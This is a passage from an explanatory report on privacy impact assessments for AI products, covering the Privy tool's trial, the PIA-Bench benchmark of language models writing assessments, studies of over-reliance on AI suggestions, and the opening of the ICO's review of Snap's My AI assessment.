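- **Ability:** they may want to act but find the tools too confusing.

A person has to get past all three. Someone who knows that a meeting assistant keeps recordings, and wants to delete them, will still fail if they can't find the setting.

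Privy-Template has three fixed questions, one for each barrier, about how the product's design could make users more aware of the risk, motivate them to address it, and enable them to manage it. Privy-LLM tailors these questions to the product and risk. The LLM generates three features, one for each barrier, then "flips" each into an open question for the user. For the tutor's surveillance risk, one question was about how to give users tools to "control, limit, or delete collected data".

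The next table gives invented questions and answers for the risk that managers use the meeting assistant to rate employees.

| Barrier | Question that Privy-LLM might write | Answer the team might give |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | How could attendees learn who will see records of what they say? | A notice names the recipients when someone joins the call |
| Motivation | How could the assistant show attendees why those records matter? | Each attendee sees the passages about them before the summary goes out |
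| Ability | How could attendees limit what the assistant keeps about them? | Anyone can pause the recording or delete their own remarks |

The designers had two reasons for using questions. They consider mitigation the work of a whole team over time, so they wanted Privy to start a conversation rather than end it. They also wanted users to come up with solutions that fit their own product, since a ready-made list would be easy to paste into the plan without thinking.

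There is a good argument for giving more help, though. One of the 11 practitioners asked for "some sort of AI-powered actionable item", and an open question won't help a product manager who doesn't know which technical solutions exist. PILLAR's suggested patterns would be more useful at that point. Privy-LLM's questions are also less open than they seem, because the LLM has already generated a feature idea. A question about tools to delete data nearly reveals the answer, and a user could simply rephrase it as a statement.

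A more serious limitation is that the framework is about what users can do to protect themselves. Das and colleagues mostly considered threats from outsiders and other people, and often assumed that users could trust the company providing the service. They warned against putting the whole burden on users when the threat comes from the company or another institution, and said such cases may need regulation instead.

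The meeting assistant is such a case, since the people misusing it are the employer's own managers. An employee who knows about the ratings and dislikes them may still not dare to press the pause button while the manager is watching. Settings also can't help a family member who walks past the camera. The assistant would be safer if it worked without video or kept no record of who said what. Privy lets a team write this in its plan, but none of the three standard questions covers whether the product needs the data at all, which the GDPR's necessity test does cover.

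### The shared report

At the end, Privy-LLM compiles everything into a report with sections on the product, its privacy risks and the mitigations. The team can edit the report and share it through a link. With Privy-Template, the completed worksheet is the report.

In the conference talk *Envisioning and Mitigating Privacy Risks for Consumer-Facing AI Product Concepts*, Lee (2026) describes a Privy assessment as a "first draft" that a team writes before involving privacy specialists, who can then concentrate on the decisions that matter most. In a policy abstract about *Privy*, its designers suggest that companies could also pass the reports to lawyers, auditors and regulators. Because every report uses the same twelve risk names, an organisation could also look for risks that recur across its products.

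A lawyer in Europe would still have a lot to add to the report, which has no dedicated place for the legal basis, necessity and proportionality, or residual risk. A company could, for example, copy the risks and mitigations into the Catalan template and complete the rest there. According to the abstract, Privy should support people without privacy expertise, not replace expert review. However, the workflow doesn't require an expert to approve the report, so each company has to add that step itself.

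## The controlled trial of Privy with and without a language model

*Privy* reports a trial of what the LLM adds, in which the tool's designers randomly assigned 24 practitioners to write a short PIA, 12 with Privy-LLM and 12 with the Privy-Template worksheet. Thirteen privacy experts then rated the PIAs.

### How the trial worked

The researchers found the practitioners through their own professional networks. All had designed or built consumer AI products. Twenty worked in the United States and four in Britain. None was a privacy expert, although four called themselves knowledgeable about privacy and 15 said they had some knowledge. Each took part in a 90-minute video call and received a $150 gift card.

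Half of the practitioners assessed the AI meeting assistant and the other half assessed Dynamic Audience Selection, rather than products of their own. Dynamic Audience Selection is a social media feature that lets people choose who sees a post by typing instructions such as "+friends in music groups, -relatives". It needs access to users' posts and contact information. Six people assessed each product with each version of Privy.

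After a short demonstration of the tool, participants had 25 minutes to describe the three risks they thought most important to mitigate, and 15 minutes to write a mitigation plan. They thought aloud as they worked, and after each stage the researchers asked them how they had approached it.

Ten of the 13 experts worked in industry and three in academia, and none had come across Privy before. Each read four reports on the same product, two from each version, without knowing which was which. The researchers had planned for 12 experts, which would have given every report two readers, but they ended up with 13, so four reports had three readers.

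The experts rated their agreement with statements about each report, for example that a risk description was clear or that a plan was practical. Ratings ran from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), with no neutral option between 3 ("slightly disagree") and 4 ("slightly agree").

### The experts' ratings

| Statement (average rating, 1 to 6) | Privy-LLM | Privy-Template |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is relevant to the product | 5.09 | 4.06 |
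| The risk could have a significant impact | 5.46 | 4.49 |
| The plan is effective in addressing the risk | 4.37 | 3.35 |
| The plan is a good starting point for the team | 4.69 | 3.42 |
| The plan is tailored to the product | 4.96 | 3.46 |
| The plan is practical | 4.42 | 3.42 |

Privy-LLM scored about a point or more above the template on every measure. The template's users did reasonably well at finding risks, but the experts leaned towards disagreeing with all four statements about those users' mitigation plans. The abstract says that experts deemed the assessments "high quality", which fits those made with Privy-LLM much better than those made with the template.

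The LLM also made the reports more consistent in quality. The standard deviation of the ratings for how well a plan fitted the product was 0.82 with the LLM and 1.70 with the template. A company that has to rely on whichever engineer is free might value this consistency as much as the higher average.

The steps on a rating scale may not be equal, so the researchers also used ordinal logistic regression, which relies only on the order of the answers. For each point on the scale, such as "agree", it compares the odds that reports from each version get at least that rating. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 25% chance means odds of 1 to 3. The method assumes that the LLM multiplies the odds by the same amount at every point on the scale. This multiplier is called the odds ratio, and the coefficient β is its natural logarithm.

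For the statement that the report as a whole was a high-quality assessment, β was 2.45, which gives an odds ratio of about 11.6 (e^2.45). If a template report had a 25% chance of getting "agree" or better on this statement, the LLM version would raise the odds from 1/3 to about 3.9, which is a 79% chance. A good rating would be about three times as likely, although its odds would be 11.6 times as high. The smallest coefficient, 1.65 for practicality, gives an odds ratio of about 5.2 and would raise a 25% chance to 63%.

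The overall difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the p-value probably overstates the strength of the evidence. The regression accounted for some experts being harsher than others but, as the paper describes it, the analysis of whole reports did not account for two or three experts rating the same report. Two low ratings of one weak report give less evidence about the tool than low ratings of two different reports.

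The groups also differed by chance. Five of the seven research scientists in the trial used Privy-LLM, but only one of the five software engineers did. Research scientists probably have more practice at writing reports, so some of the gap may come from the participants rather than the tool. *Privy* does not report how often two experts agreed about the same report. This matters because the researchers who rated Farsight's harms barely agreed with each other.

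### Practitioners trusted their plans more than the experts did

The practitioners judged their plans effective for 56 of the 72 risks (78%). The experts' average rating of how well the same plans addressed the risks was 3.86 across both versions, just below "slightly agree". The two groups used different scales, so the gap between them can't be measured exactly. The groups' views of the risks themselves were closer. The practitioners rated 55 of the 72 risks as highly relevant and 47 as highly severe, and the experts' averages were 4.58 for relevance and 4.97 for severity.

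Most people can see that a meeting recording might embarrass someone, but beginners find mitigations harder to judge, probably because that requires knowing how such fixes fail. One participant who assessed the meeting assistant proposed "strong conditional access policies" for employees' access to data. These would keep out a curious colleague, but not a manager who has permission to see the recordings.

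Other ideas were better suited to the product. One participant wanted Dynamic Audience Selection to show people a sample of the contacts who would see a post, so that they would think twice. Another noticed that if users defined their own groups by hand, the feature would need much less data but would no longer serve a purpose. A template user questioned whether a product needs the camera and microphone all the time. Two template users asked for examples of how similar products had dealt with similar risks. Privy links to real incidents but not to examples of this kind.

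Overconfidence could do some harm. One template user felt "more confident that we have a solution here and we can move forward". The researchers present this as a benefit, because many practitioners avoid privacy work for lack of confidence. But the experts rated the template group's plans only 3.35 on average for addressing the risks. A team reassured by a weak plan may be less likely to ask a specialist.

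The practitioners' opinions of the tools did not reflect the quality of their reports either. On the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, Privy-LLM averaged 76.04 and Privy-Template 75.63. The researchers also asked whether the tool had helped with each of its five design goals, and found no significant differences. Privy-LLM's users gave slightly lower ratings on all five, most noticeably for help with mitigations (β = −1.38, p = 0.10). With 12 people in each group, only a large difference would have been significant.

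Each participant used only one version, so they had no way to compare the two or to know how an expert would judge their report. A company that chose between the versions by surveying its staff would see no reason to pay for the LLM.

### No group without Privy

All 24 participants used Privy. No group filled in an ordinary PIA form, started from a blank page or used a general-purpose chatbot. The trial therefore shows what the LLM adds to Privy, but it does not compare Privy with a company's existing process.

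The evidence for Privy itself is the experts' ratings, which have no baseline, and participants' own accounts. After the exercise, ten of the 24 participants saw more risks or fewer benefits in the product than before. One template user said there was a lot they "had not considered previously". These responses are encouraging, but 40 minutes of thinking about privacy with any form might have had the same effect.

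The trial also had no reports written by an LLM alone, so it can't show how much the practitioners contributed. The researchers called for a benchmark that compares LLM assessments with those of experts, and Zheng, Mai and colleagues (2026) have since built one in *PIA-Bench*.

Privy's designers acknowledge several other limits:

- **Products:** They chose the products themselves, to keep the comparison controlled and to fit it into 90 minutes. They accept that people may approach the risks of their own products differently.
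- **Time:** Participants had much less time than a real team, which would return to its assessment as the design changed.
- **People:** All the participants worked in the United States or Britain.
- **Model:** A company could use a more advanced LLM or adapt one to its own field, which the designers expect would improve the results.

The choice of products could matter a lot. People who assess their own product know things that a short description leaves out, such as which outside firm stores the recordings, but they also have a motive to play down the risks. Participants in the trial had neither. Both product concepts had also appeared in earlier research, so the LLM's training data may have included discussions of their risks, which it would not for a new idea.

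### Risks that nobody counted

The experts rated the three risks in each report, but no one checked for risks the report had missed. Li and colleagues' test of PrivacyAkinator measured coverage against a reference list, which this trial lacked. A report on the meeting assistant could describe three minor risks accurately, leave out the possibility of managers spying on staff, and still score well for relevance and clarity.

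The trial provides some indirect evidence about omissions. The researchers asked each expert to name the three types of risk that mattered most for the product, and published these choices beside the practitioners'. The table shows the types on which the groups differed most. Six practitioners used each version of Privy for each product. Seven experts assessed the meeting assistant and six assessed Dynamic Audience Selection.

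| Product | Risk type | Times chosen with Privy-Template | Times chosen with Privy-LLM | Times chosen by experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting assistant | Surveillance | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| Meeting assistant | Exclusion | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Meeting assistant | Exposure | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Dynamic Audience Selection | Surveillance | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Dynamic Audience Selection | Aggregation | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Dynamic Audience Selection | Intrusion | 0 | 3 | 0 |

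All seven experts chose surveillance for the meeting assistant, but it came up only three times in the LLM group's six reports. For Dynamic Audience Selection, the LLM group chose surveillance three times as often as the experts and never chose aggregation, the experts' most common choice. The LLM group did better on exclusion, which no one in the template group chose for the meeting assistant. Across all twelve risk types, the template group's choices were, if anything, slightly closer to the experts'.

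The numbers are small, and the researchers warn against reading much into them. The experts also read practitioners' reports during the same exercise, which may have influenced their own choices. Still, there is no sign in the table that the LLM helped people choose the risks experts would choose. The LLM's advantage may be mostly in describing a risk well once someone has chosen it.

### Whether better writing explains the ratings

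If the LLM mainly improves descriptions, the experts may partly have been rewarding good writing. Raters in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found LLM paraphrases of scientific texts clearer than the originals, though they preferred the human version in a substantial share of cases. *Style over Substance?* (2026), a study of peer review by LLMs, cites preliminary evidence that human reviewers rate the same scientific content lower when the English sounds non-native. It also cites a simulated peer review in which writing style was only modestly associated with recommendations to publish.

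Some of the trial's results fit this explanation. Clarity had the largest coefficient of the four ratings of the risks themselves (β = 2.39). The severity rating may also depend on wording, since the experts rated whether the risk as described could have a significant impact. An LLM's description of "vulnerable employees" losing their jobs will probably get a higher severity rating than an engineer's "manager sees recording", even if both mean the same thing.

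For correctness, the experts judged whether each description matched its risk type, such as disclosure or exposure. Privy-LLM writes an example for each type, so a user who accepts a suggestion gets a description and a label that already match. A template user has to work out the right label from the definitions. The LLM's advantage in correctness (β = 2.10) may show only that it uses the taxonomy consistently, which is useful but doesn't make the risks more important.

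The mitigation plans are better evidence that the LLM improved the substance. At that step Privy-LLM only asks questions, so the practitioners mostly wrote the plans themselves, yet the experts still rated them about a point higher. Participants could have reworded a question as a statement, and one said a question helped them add detail to a vague idea about limiting access. But polished LLM prose probably can't explain the whole difference, and LLM prose isn't always easier to read. Zheng and colleagues found that LLM-written assessments scored worse on a standard readability formula than those by US government agencies.

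Blinding may have been imperfect too. The experts did not know which version produced each report, but people often guess when an LLM has helped with a text, as the raters in the paraphrase study did, without much certainty. An expert who recognised the style could have scored the report higher or lower because of it.

A follow-up trial could test, with little extra work, how much of the difference in ratings came from wording rather than ideas. An LLM could tidy the wording of the template reports without adding any ideas, and the experts could then rate the original, tidied and LLM-assisted reports. If tidying closed most of the gap, companies could have people come up with the ideas themselves and use an LLM only to edit the reports.

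### Over-reliance on suggestions

The LLM's suggestions helped one participant recognise risks they would not otherwise have thought of ("I know when I see them"). Another compared the suggested examples to work out whether a problem was disclosure or exposure. A software engineer dismissed the suggestion to "obtain consent" as too obvious to deserve credit. Some participants accepted suggestions unchanged, but *Privy* does not report how many.

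Several participants worried that users would accept the LLM's suggestions uncritically. One research scientist thought a less experienced colleague might just say "sure, this looks good, and accept". Another participant deliberately came up with ideas before reading the LLM's, and proposed that the tool withhold its questions until users have written something themselves. A third proposed showing fewer suggestions at once.

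Privy's designers later compared it with ArtBot, a tool that asks people questions about paintings, in the workshop paper *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations* (von Davier, Lee and colleagues, 2026). They found that some users expected Privy to produce a finished PIA from a brief description and resisted contributing. Others distrusted the AI and put off looking at its suggestions for as long as possible, so they missed features that could have shown them their blind spots. Beginners sometimes treated the tools as experts and may have given the suggestions too much weight, while people who knew the subject occasionally found the questions condescending. Von Davier and colleagues conclude that such tools may need to adapt to each user's expertise. That would be difficult for Privy, because people who know little about privacy may also misjudge how much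 they know.

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) provides broader evidence on when people stop thinking critically about AI output. It reports a survey of 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The respondents described 936 tasks they had done with it and reported thinking critically in about 59% of them. They also rated, on a five-point scale, how confident they were that the AI could do the task, that they could do it without AI, and that they could evaluate the result.

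People who were more confident in the AI were less likely to report critical thinking (β = −0.69). This coefficient comes from an ordinary logistic regression with a yes-or-no outcome, so it can be read like those in the Privy trial. Each extra point of confidence in the AI is associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking (e^−0.69 ≈ 0.5). The odds are about 30% higher for each extra point of confidence in one's own ability (β = 0.26) and about 36% higher for each extra point of confidence in evaluating the AI's work (β = 0.31). Akgun and Toker (2026), in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, interpret this to mean that the effect of confidence on critical thinking depends on whether people are confident in themselves or in the AI.

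Many of Privy's intended users will have little confidence in their own judgement about privacy and may trust the LLM's. According to the survey, people like this are the least likely to think critically. Some respondents also said that they couldn't check AI answers on unfamiliar subjects, had no time to, or thought that checking was someone else's job, and practitioners often say the same about privacy.

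Privy's designers draw a more optimistic conclusion from the survey. They note that confidence in one's own work goes with more critical thinking, and that Privy-LLM's users felt capable. But the survey asked about confidence in doing the task without AI, and someone who feels capable because the LLM supplied a list of risks may not have that confidence.

The survey relied on people's accounts of their own thinking, and Lee and colleagues say it doesn't establish causation. Some respondents also confused less effort with less critical thinking.

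*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) shows experimentally that using AI can cause people to do worse once it is removed, though on tasks other than privacy assessment. In one experiment, participants solved fraction problems either alone or with an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used AI solved 71% of these, compared with 77% for those who had worked alone. The gap was larger in an earlier version of the experiment, 57% to 74%, but the way the researchers excluded weak participants may have exaggerated it.

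The 61% of AI users who mostly asked for direct answers did worst afterwards, solving 65% of the last problems. Those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as people who had worked alone. Because people chose how to use the AI, this comparison does not prove that hints are harmless, but it supports Privy's choice to ask questions about mitigations. In the risk step, however, the LLM supplies complete descriptions, and a practitioner who copies them may be no better prepared for the next product.

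Fractions are a poor comparison for privacy work, however, because the participants already knew how to do them. The AI mostly took away practice, whereas a list of privacy risks can teach people something new. After using Farsight, people listed more harms without help than they had before. The Privy trial did not have participants write a second assessment alone, so it can't show which effect is stronger.

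The trial may also have hidden some over-reliance. Participants thought aloud while a researcher watched, and had to explain how they had reached their answers. Few people would accept twelve suggestions without reading them under those conditions, but an engineer working alone to a deadline might.

### What happens to the finished report

The trial ended when the reports were written and rated. Nobody was going to build either product, so the trial could not show whether using Privy leads teams to delay a launch or drop a feature. The researchers say that future studies should follow real teams over time to see whether tools like Privy change product decisions.

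Participants had doubts about whether identifying risks with Privy would lead companies to address them. A machine learning engineer said that developers can point out risks, but leadership decides whether to act on them or release the feature anyway. A product designer expected their boss to say that privacy was not the first priority unless someone else raised it. Another participant thought that if developers used Privy, "none of these reports would reach leadership", because no developer would want to admit having missed something. This participant suggested that compliance or security teams might benefit more from it.

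If that participant is right, a better tool could make the problem worse, because a clearer description of a risk is stronger evidence against the person who failed to prevent it. A company could reduce the fear by requiring a report for every product, so that writing one would not look like an admission of fault. One participant wanted to share the work with a lawyer and teammates, which would also spread the responsibility, but in the trial each person worked alone.

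## PIA-Bench: language models writing the assessment alone

PIA-Bench tests what LLMs produce without a practitioner, a question the Privy trial left open. Zheng and colleagues, from the University of Edinburgh and Carnegie Mellon University, gave LLMs descriptions of systems that US government agencies run, asked for each system's privacy risks and mitigations, and compared the answers with those the agencies had published. One of the four researchers, Hao-Ping Lee, was also the lead author of *Privy*.

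### From 499 published assessments to 73

Section 208 requires US agencies to publish their PIAs, so researchers have many real ones to study. Zheng and colleagues collected 499 from five agencies, but most were unsuitable for a fair test because they mix risk analysis into the system description. GSA, the agency that manages property and buys technology for the US government, uses this layout in its PIA for USAi, an AI product. The section on auditing covers both how the agency checks its own practices and which privacy risks relate to auditing, so an LLM given the whole section could copy the risks from it.

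The researchers therefore had GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, sort the documents by how easily the analysis could be separated from the description. They kept only the 73 in which the two separated cleanly.

| Agency | PIAs collected | PIAs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Agriculture | 87 | 45 |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | 47 | 25 |
| Office of Personnel Management | 99 | 2 |
| General Services Administration (GSA) | 66 | 1 |
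| Department of Health and Human Services | 200 | 0 |
| Total | 499 | 73 |

Two agencies supplied 70 of the 73, and the health department dropped out entirely, so the benchmark probably contains few medical systems.

GPT-5.4 then labelled the text of each PIA with eight kinds of information: context, purpose, legal basis, types of data, operations, recipients, retention and supporting technology. The tested models received the agency's own wording under these headings. The 73 documents contain 3,934 sections, an average of 54 each, so the models had far more information than the few sentences of a product concept would provide.

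GPT-5.4 also extracted the reference answers, which are the passages where the agency states a risk or a mitigation. A safeguard counts as a mitigation only if the agency presents it as a response to a risk. For example, "The system uses encryption at rest" does not count on its own, but it would if the agency introduced it with "to address this risk". The reference answers contain 451 risk passages and 831 mitigation passages, or about six and eleven per PIA.

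The researchers checked the extraction against human annotations of 151 sections from three of the PIAs. GPT-5.4 found 96% of the passages and marked none wrongly. Simple rules that looked for headings and labels found 92% of the passages, and 92% of what they marked was correct, so the task was fairly easy in documents this tidy. The extraction is probably not the benchmark's weak point, although three PIAs are a small sample.

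### Precision, recall and F1

In an invented example, the Department of Agriculture's PIA for a farm loan system lists six privacy risks. An LLM reads a description of the system and lists eight, three of which match the department's.

The LLM's precision is 3/8, or 0.375, and its recall (the same as coverage) is 3/6, or 0.5. F1 combines these two scores, which the LINDDUN GO benchmark also uses, as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.43.

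F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low. If the LLM listed a single risk and it matched, precision would be 1 and recall 0.17. The ordinary average of the two would be 0.58, but F1 would be 0.29.

Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, judged which items matched. Its instructions were to match two items only if they concerned the same privacy problem and the same kind of data, to match each item with no more than one other, and to reject doubtful matches. For example, "Hackers could steal applicants' data" would not match "contractors can still open loan files after their contracts end", although both are about unauthorised access.

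Each model could list up to ten risks and ten mitigations per system, which limited the mitigation scores. Across 73 systems, a model could offer at most 730 mitigations, so at least 101 of the 831 in the reference had to go unmatched.

### The scores

Zheng and colleagues tested five models, each with a plain prompt and with a step-by-step prompt. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over the 73 systems and three runs.

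| Model | Risks, plain prompt | Risks, step by step | Mitigations, plain prompt | Mitigations, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.215 | 0.292 | 0.299 | 0.333 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.315 | 0.320 | 0.364 | 0.351 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.305 | 0.372 | 0.364 | 0.373 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | 0.319 | 0.315 | 0.354 | 0.350 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.364 | 0.397 | 0.418 | 0.423 |

For comparison, the researchers scored each agency's real analysis against the analysis of a different, randomly chosen system. Because all PIAs share some content, even these mismatched analyses scored about 0.19 for both risks and mitigations. The best model, GPT-5.4-mini, scored about twice that. It found 42% of the agencies' risks, and 44% of the risks it listed were ones the agencies had named.

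In a PIA, missing a risk is worse than suggesting an unnecessary one, because a team can delete an irrelevant suggestion in seconds but may never consider a risk the model missed. F1 weights the two errors equally. On recall alone, Llama-3.1-8B did better than GPT-5.4-mini (0.47 against 0.42), though it suggested more irrelevant risks. Qwen2.5-14B had the highest precision for risks, 0.53, but found only 27% of them.

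The models also had to put the most important risks first. If only the first three risks on each list count, the best model's F1 for risks falls to 0.269. Part of the drop is unavoidable, since even a perfect list of three would score only 0.67 against six reference risks. But a reader who looks only at the top of the list would get much less than the main score suggests.

The step-by-step prompt used chain-of-thought prompting, which often helps with reasoning tasks. It asked the model to work through whose data the system holds, who can access the data and what could go wrong before naming any risks or mitigations. This raised F1 for risks by 0.077 for the weakest model and by 0.033 for the best, but made no difference for Qwen2.5-14B or the DeepSeek model. The DeepSeek model already reasons before it answers, which may be why it gained nothing. For mitigations, the effect ranged from a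 small loss to a small gain.

### Risks the models missed

Zheng and colleagues could assign 181 of the 451 risks to a single topic, and calculated how often the models missed the risks in each. The models missed 91.2% of the risks about people's ability to see, correct or challenge their records. They missed 30.5% of the risks about security breaches and unauthorised access, the most common topic. These figures pool all five models, so the best one may have done better on both topics.

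If the farm loan system wrongly records that a farmer defaulted on an earlier loan, and the farmer can't see the record, the department could refuse the farmer loans for years without any breach of security. The practitioners whom Lee and colleagues interviewed also overlooked similar risks, so a team that relied on one of these models would tend to get back the risks it already had in mind.

The design of the test may have exaggerated the gap. None of the eight kinds of information covers notice, consent or people's access to their own records, so sections that only explain how to correct a mistake may never have reached the models. The models also had to quote the text that showed each risk, which is difficult when the risk is that the system lacks something.

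### Why mitigations scored higher

Averaged over all models and prompts, F1 was 0.363 for mitigations and 0.321 for risks. Zheng and colleagues suggest that standard controls such as encryption and access restrictions recur across PIAs, while risks often depend on what a particular system does.

The comparison with the wrong system gives that explanation little support, though it is plausible. If mitigations were much more interchangeable than risks, one agency's mitigations should match another's more often than its risks do, but both came out at about 0.19. The descriptions may also have given away some of the answers. For example, the "retention" section would include how long the department keeps loan files, and the department may later cite the same time limit as a mitigation. The step-by-step prompt also told the models to prefer mitigations that the system already had.

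To the extent that this happened, the models were identifying existing safeguards rather than proposing new ones. That helps document a finished system, but a product concept does not yet have safeguards to identify.

### Readability

PIA-Bench also measures how easy the assessments are to read, with the Flesch Reading Ease formula from 1948:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

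Higher scores mean easier text, and anything below 30 counts as very difficult. "We keep farmers' bank details forever" scores about 60. "The system retains applicants' financial information indefinitely" scores about −42. It is only one word longer, but it scores much lower because its words average almost three syllables.

The agencies' risk passages averaged 29.2 and their mitigations 22.5. Every model scored lower on both, and GPT-5.4-mini got just under 20. Members of the public who want to know what an agency does with their data would struggle to read either version.

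The formula only counts words and syllables, so a short, vague sentence scores well. For example, "Data may be at risk" is very easy to read but gives the farmer no useful information. The privacy experts in the Privy trial judged clarity by reading the reports, and they preferred those that practitioners had written with an LLM's help.

### The agencies' answers as the standard

A model loses precision for every risk it names that the agency did not write down, even if the risk is sound. For example, if GPT-5.4-mini pointed out that loan officers could infer a farmer's illness from a gap in income, and the department had not listed that risk, the answer would count as an error. The agencies also stated 95 times that some aspect of a system posed no privacy risk, and a model that disagreed would lose points.

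The low scores are therefore less informative if the agencies' lists are incomplete. Zheng and colleagues consider the federal PIAs high-quality because agencies must publish them. The Federal Privacy Council's *Privacy Impact Assessments* states that a PIA should demonstrate that the agency fully considered privacy "from the earliest stages". But according to GAO's *Privacy* (2022), a review of 24 agencies by the US Congress's auditors, agencies do not always start PIAs early enough to affect decisions. Some privacy offices do not know about all the systems that hold personal data, or cannot make staff complete the assessments. Twenty-one of the 24 agencies reported difficulty getting enough resources for privacy work. An agency that writes its PIA after settling the design has little reason to publish a risk it has no mitigation for.

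The benchmark also lacks a human score, because no second privacy officer assessed the same 73 systems from the same descriptions. Without one, we can't tell whether the best model's 0.40 is poor. The model would be nearly as good as a person by this measure if a second officer scored 0.45, but far behind if the officer scored 0.8. Experts do differ, and those in the Privy trial did not all choose the same top risks.

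Zheng and colleagues do not report checking GPT-5.5's matching against human judgement either. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time when comparing research reports, while the experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. That is reassuring, but it rests on only ten pairs of reports. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) found that an older model, GPT-4o, marked answers to a Polish legal exam more generously than the examiners did and overlooked many legal weaknesses. PIA-Bench's strict matching rule guards against overly generous matching, but it may also have rejected some matches that a person would accept.

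Most of the systems are also ordinary government databases. By main purpose, 16 of the 73 handle regulation and casework, 13 deliver benefits such as food assistance, and 11 support research or publish data. The rest include payroll, building security and shared software. Experts convened by GAO for a later review warned that AI may expose sensitive information from raw datasets, a risk that a PIA of a payroll system is unlikely to mention. A model's score on PIA-Bench is therefore weak evidence of whether it would identify the risk that a chatbot repeats someone's medical history, or that a meeting assistant guesses who is about to resign.

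### Stronger models on neighbouring tasks

All five models tested were small, and four date from 2024 or early 2025. The fifth, GPT-5.4-mini, is a recent, smaller version of GPT-5.4. The researchers used the full GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 to build the benchmark and mark the answers, but did not test either model.

Zheng and colleagues nevertheless conclude that larger models or more reasoning will not be enough on their own. Their evidence on size is that doubling Qwen2.5 from 7 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) raised F1 for risks by 0.100 with the plain prompt but by only 0.028 with the step-by-step one. Two small models from the same family are a weak basis for predicting how the largest models would perform.

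Stronger models have produced more encouraging results on related tasks. Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *AIReg-Bench*, had ten LLMs judge whether 120 invented AI systems complied with articles of the EU AI Act, on a scale from 1 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the median of three legal experts in all but seven cases, though the experts agreed only moderately with each other (0.651 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement). Some models were too lenient, and o3-mini scored higher than the median expert in 54.2% of cases. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 could do much of what specialised software does, such as detecting contradictions in privacy policies.

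In both cases, however, the models answered a set question about a text they were given, whereas PIA-Bench requires them to come up with the questions. This difference suggests it is better to ask an LLM about one issue at a time, such as whether farmers can correct their records, than to ask for a list of risks.

In *From Regulation to Implementation*, Bücheler, Watson and Richards (2026) had five models write a whole DPIA for a hypothetical case, 20 times with each of four prompts. They measured how consistently the same fields appeared across runs, with a maximum score of 1. When the prompt contained the wording of Article 35(7) of the GDPR, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.51 and GPT-4o 0.49. When it instead listed 21 required items, such as retention and residual risk, both scored 0.77. A company that ran the same vague prompt twice could therefore get two assessments with noticeably different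 contents.

Qwen2.5-7B scored about 0.9 for consistency with every prompt, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 included more of the required fields. Across the models, the fields most often missing were compliance mechanisms, residual risk, people's rights over their data, storage limits and data minimisation (collecting no more than necessary). PIA-Bench also found gaps around people's rights, but this test included a stronger model. Bücheler and colleagues checked whether the fields were present and complete, not whether a privacy expert would agree with what the models wrote in them.

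PIA-Bench also doesn't cover how risks are rated. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five LLMs consistently rated cybersecurity risks lower than human professionals did. If LLMs did the same in a PIA, they could identify the right risk but rate it too low for anyone to act on.

### Whether to automate the formal assessment

Zheng and colleagues conclude that current LLMs "are not yet suitable for automating formal PIAs". They recommend tools that combine knowledge of PIAs, a structured workflow, traceable evidence and human oversight, and suggest building on LINDDUN and CNIL's knowledge bases. Privy, which Lee helped to design, takes a similar approach, so the recommendation is not from a neutral party.

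Five small models, given one prompt and no tools, reproduced less than half of what agencies had published. That doesn't fully support so broad a conclusion, because larger models might do much better and some of the mismatches may be good ideas that the agencies missed. Privacy experts could check for such ideas by reviewing a sample of the unmatched risks and counting how many belong in the assessment.

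The advice to keep people involved is still sound, because a high F1 would show only that a model writes what agencies usually write. Many privacy professionals already use LLMs in a more limited way. The *AI Use Toolkit* (2026), from the professional association IAPP, offers them ready-made prompts for routine work and marks where human judgement must stay in control. No one has yet directly compared this approach with letting a model write the assessment alone, so a company cannot know how much better or worse its assessments would be if it took people out of the process.

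## Snap's My AI: an assessment rewritten under a regulator's eye

Snap, the company behind the messaging app Snapchat, wrote its DPIA for a product it was about to launch, unlike the practitioners in the Privy trial. The first version is dated three days before Snap released the product, a chatbot called My AI. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), later investigated whether the assessment was good enough, and Snap rewrote it. The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) compares the early versions with the final one, which shows what a regulator counts as an improvement. The ICO blacked out some details, including most user numbers.

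### What the chatbot did with people's data

Snap began considering a generative AI feature in January 2023. It launched My AI on 27 February for subscribers to its paid service, Snapchat+, and on 19 April for all UK users. According to the ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023), Snapchat had 21 million monthly users in the UK, and My AI was the first generative AI built into a major messaging platform there.

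My AI ran on OpenAI's GPT technology. Snap's early DPIAs used the example of someone who asked where to find the best Mexican food in town. Snap sent OpenAI the question, some of the user's earlier questions, whether the user was under 18, and Snap's own rules for how the chatbot should answer. It added the user's city if the user had let Snapchat use their location. Snap then checked the reply against a list of terms and showed an error message if the reply contained any of them. If the question suggested the user might buy something, Snap also sent the question, the reply, a user identifier and technical details such as the IP address to Microsoft, which put an advert into the answer.

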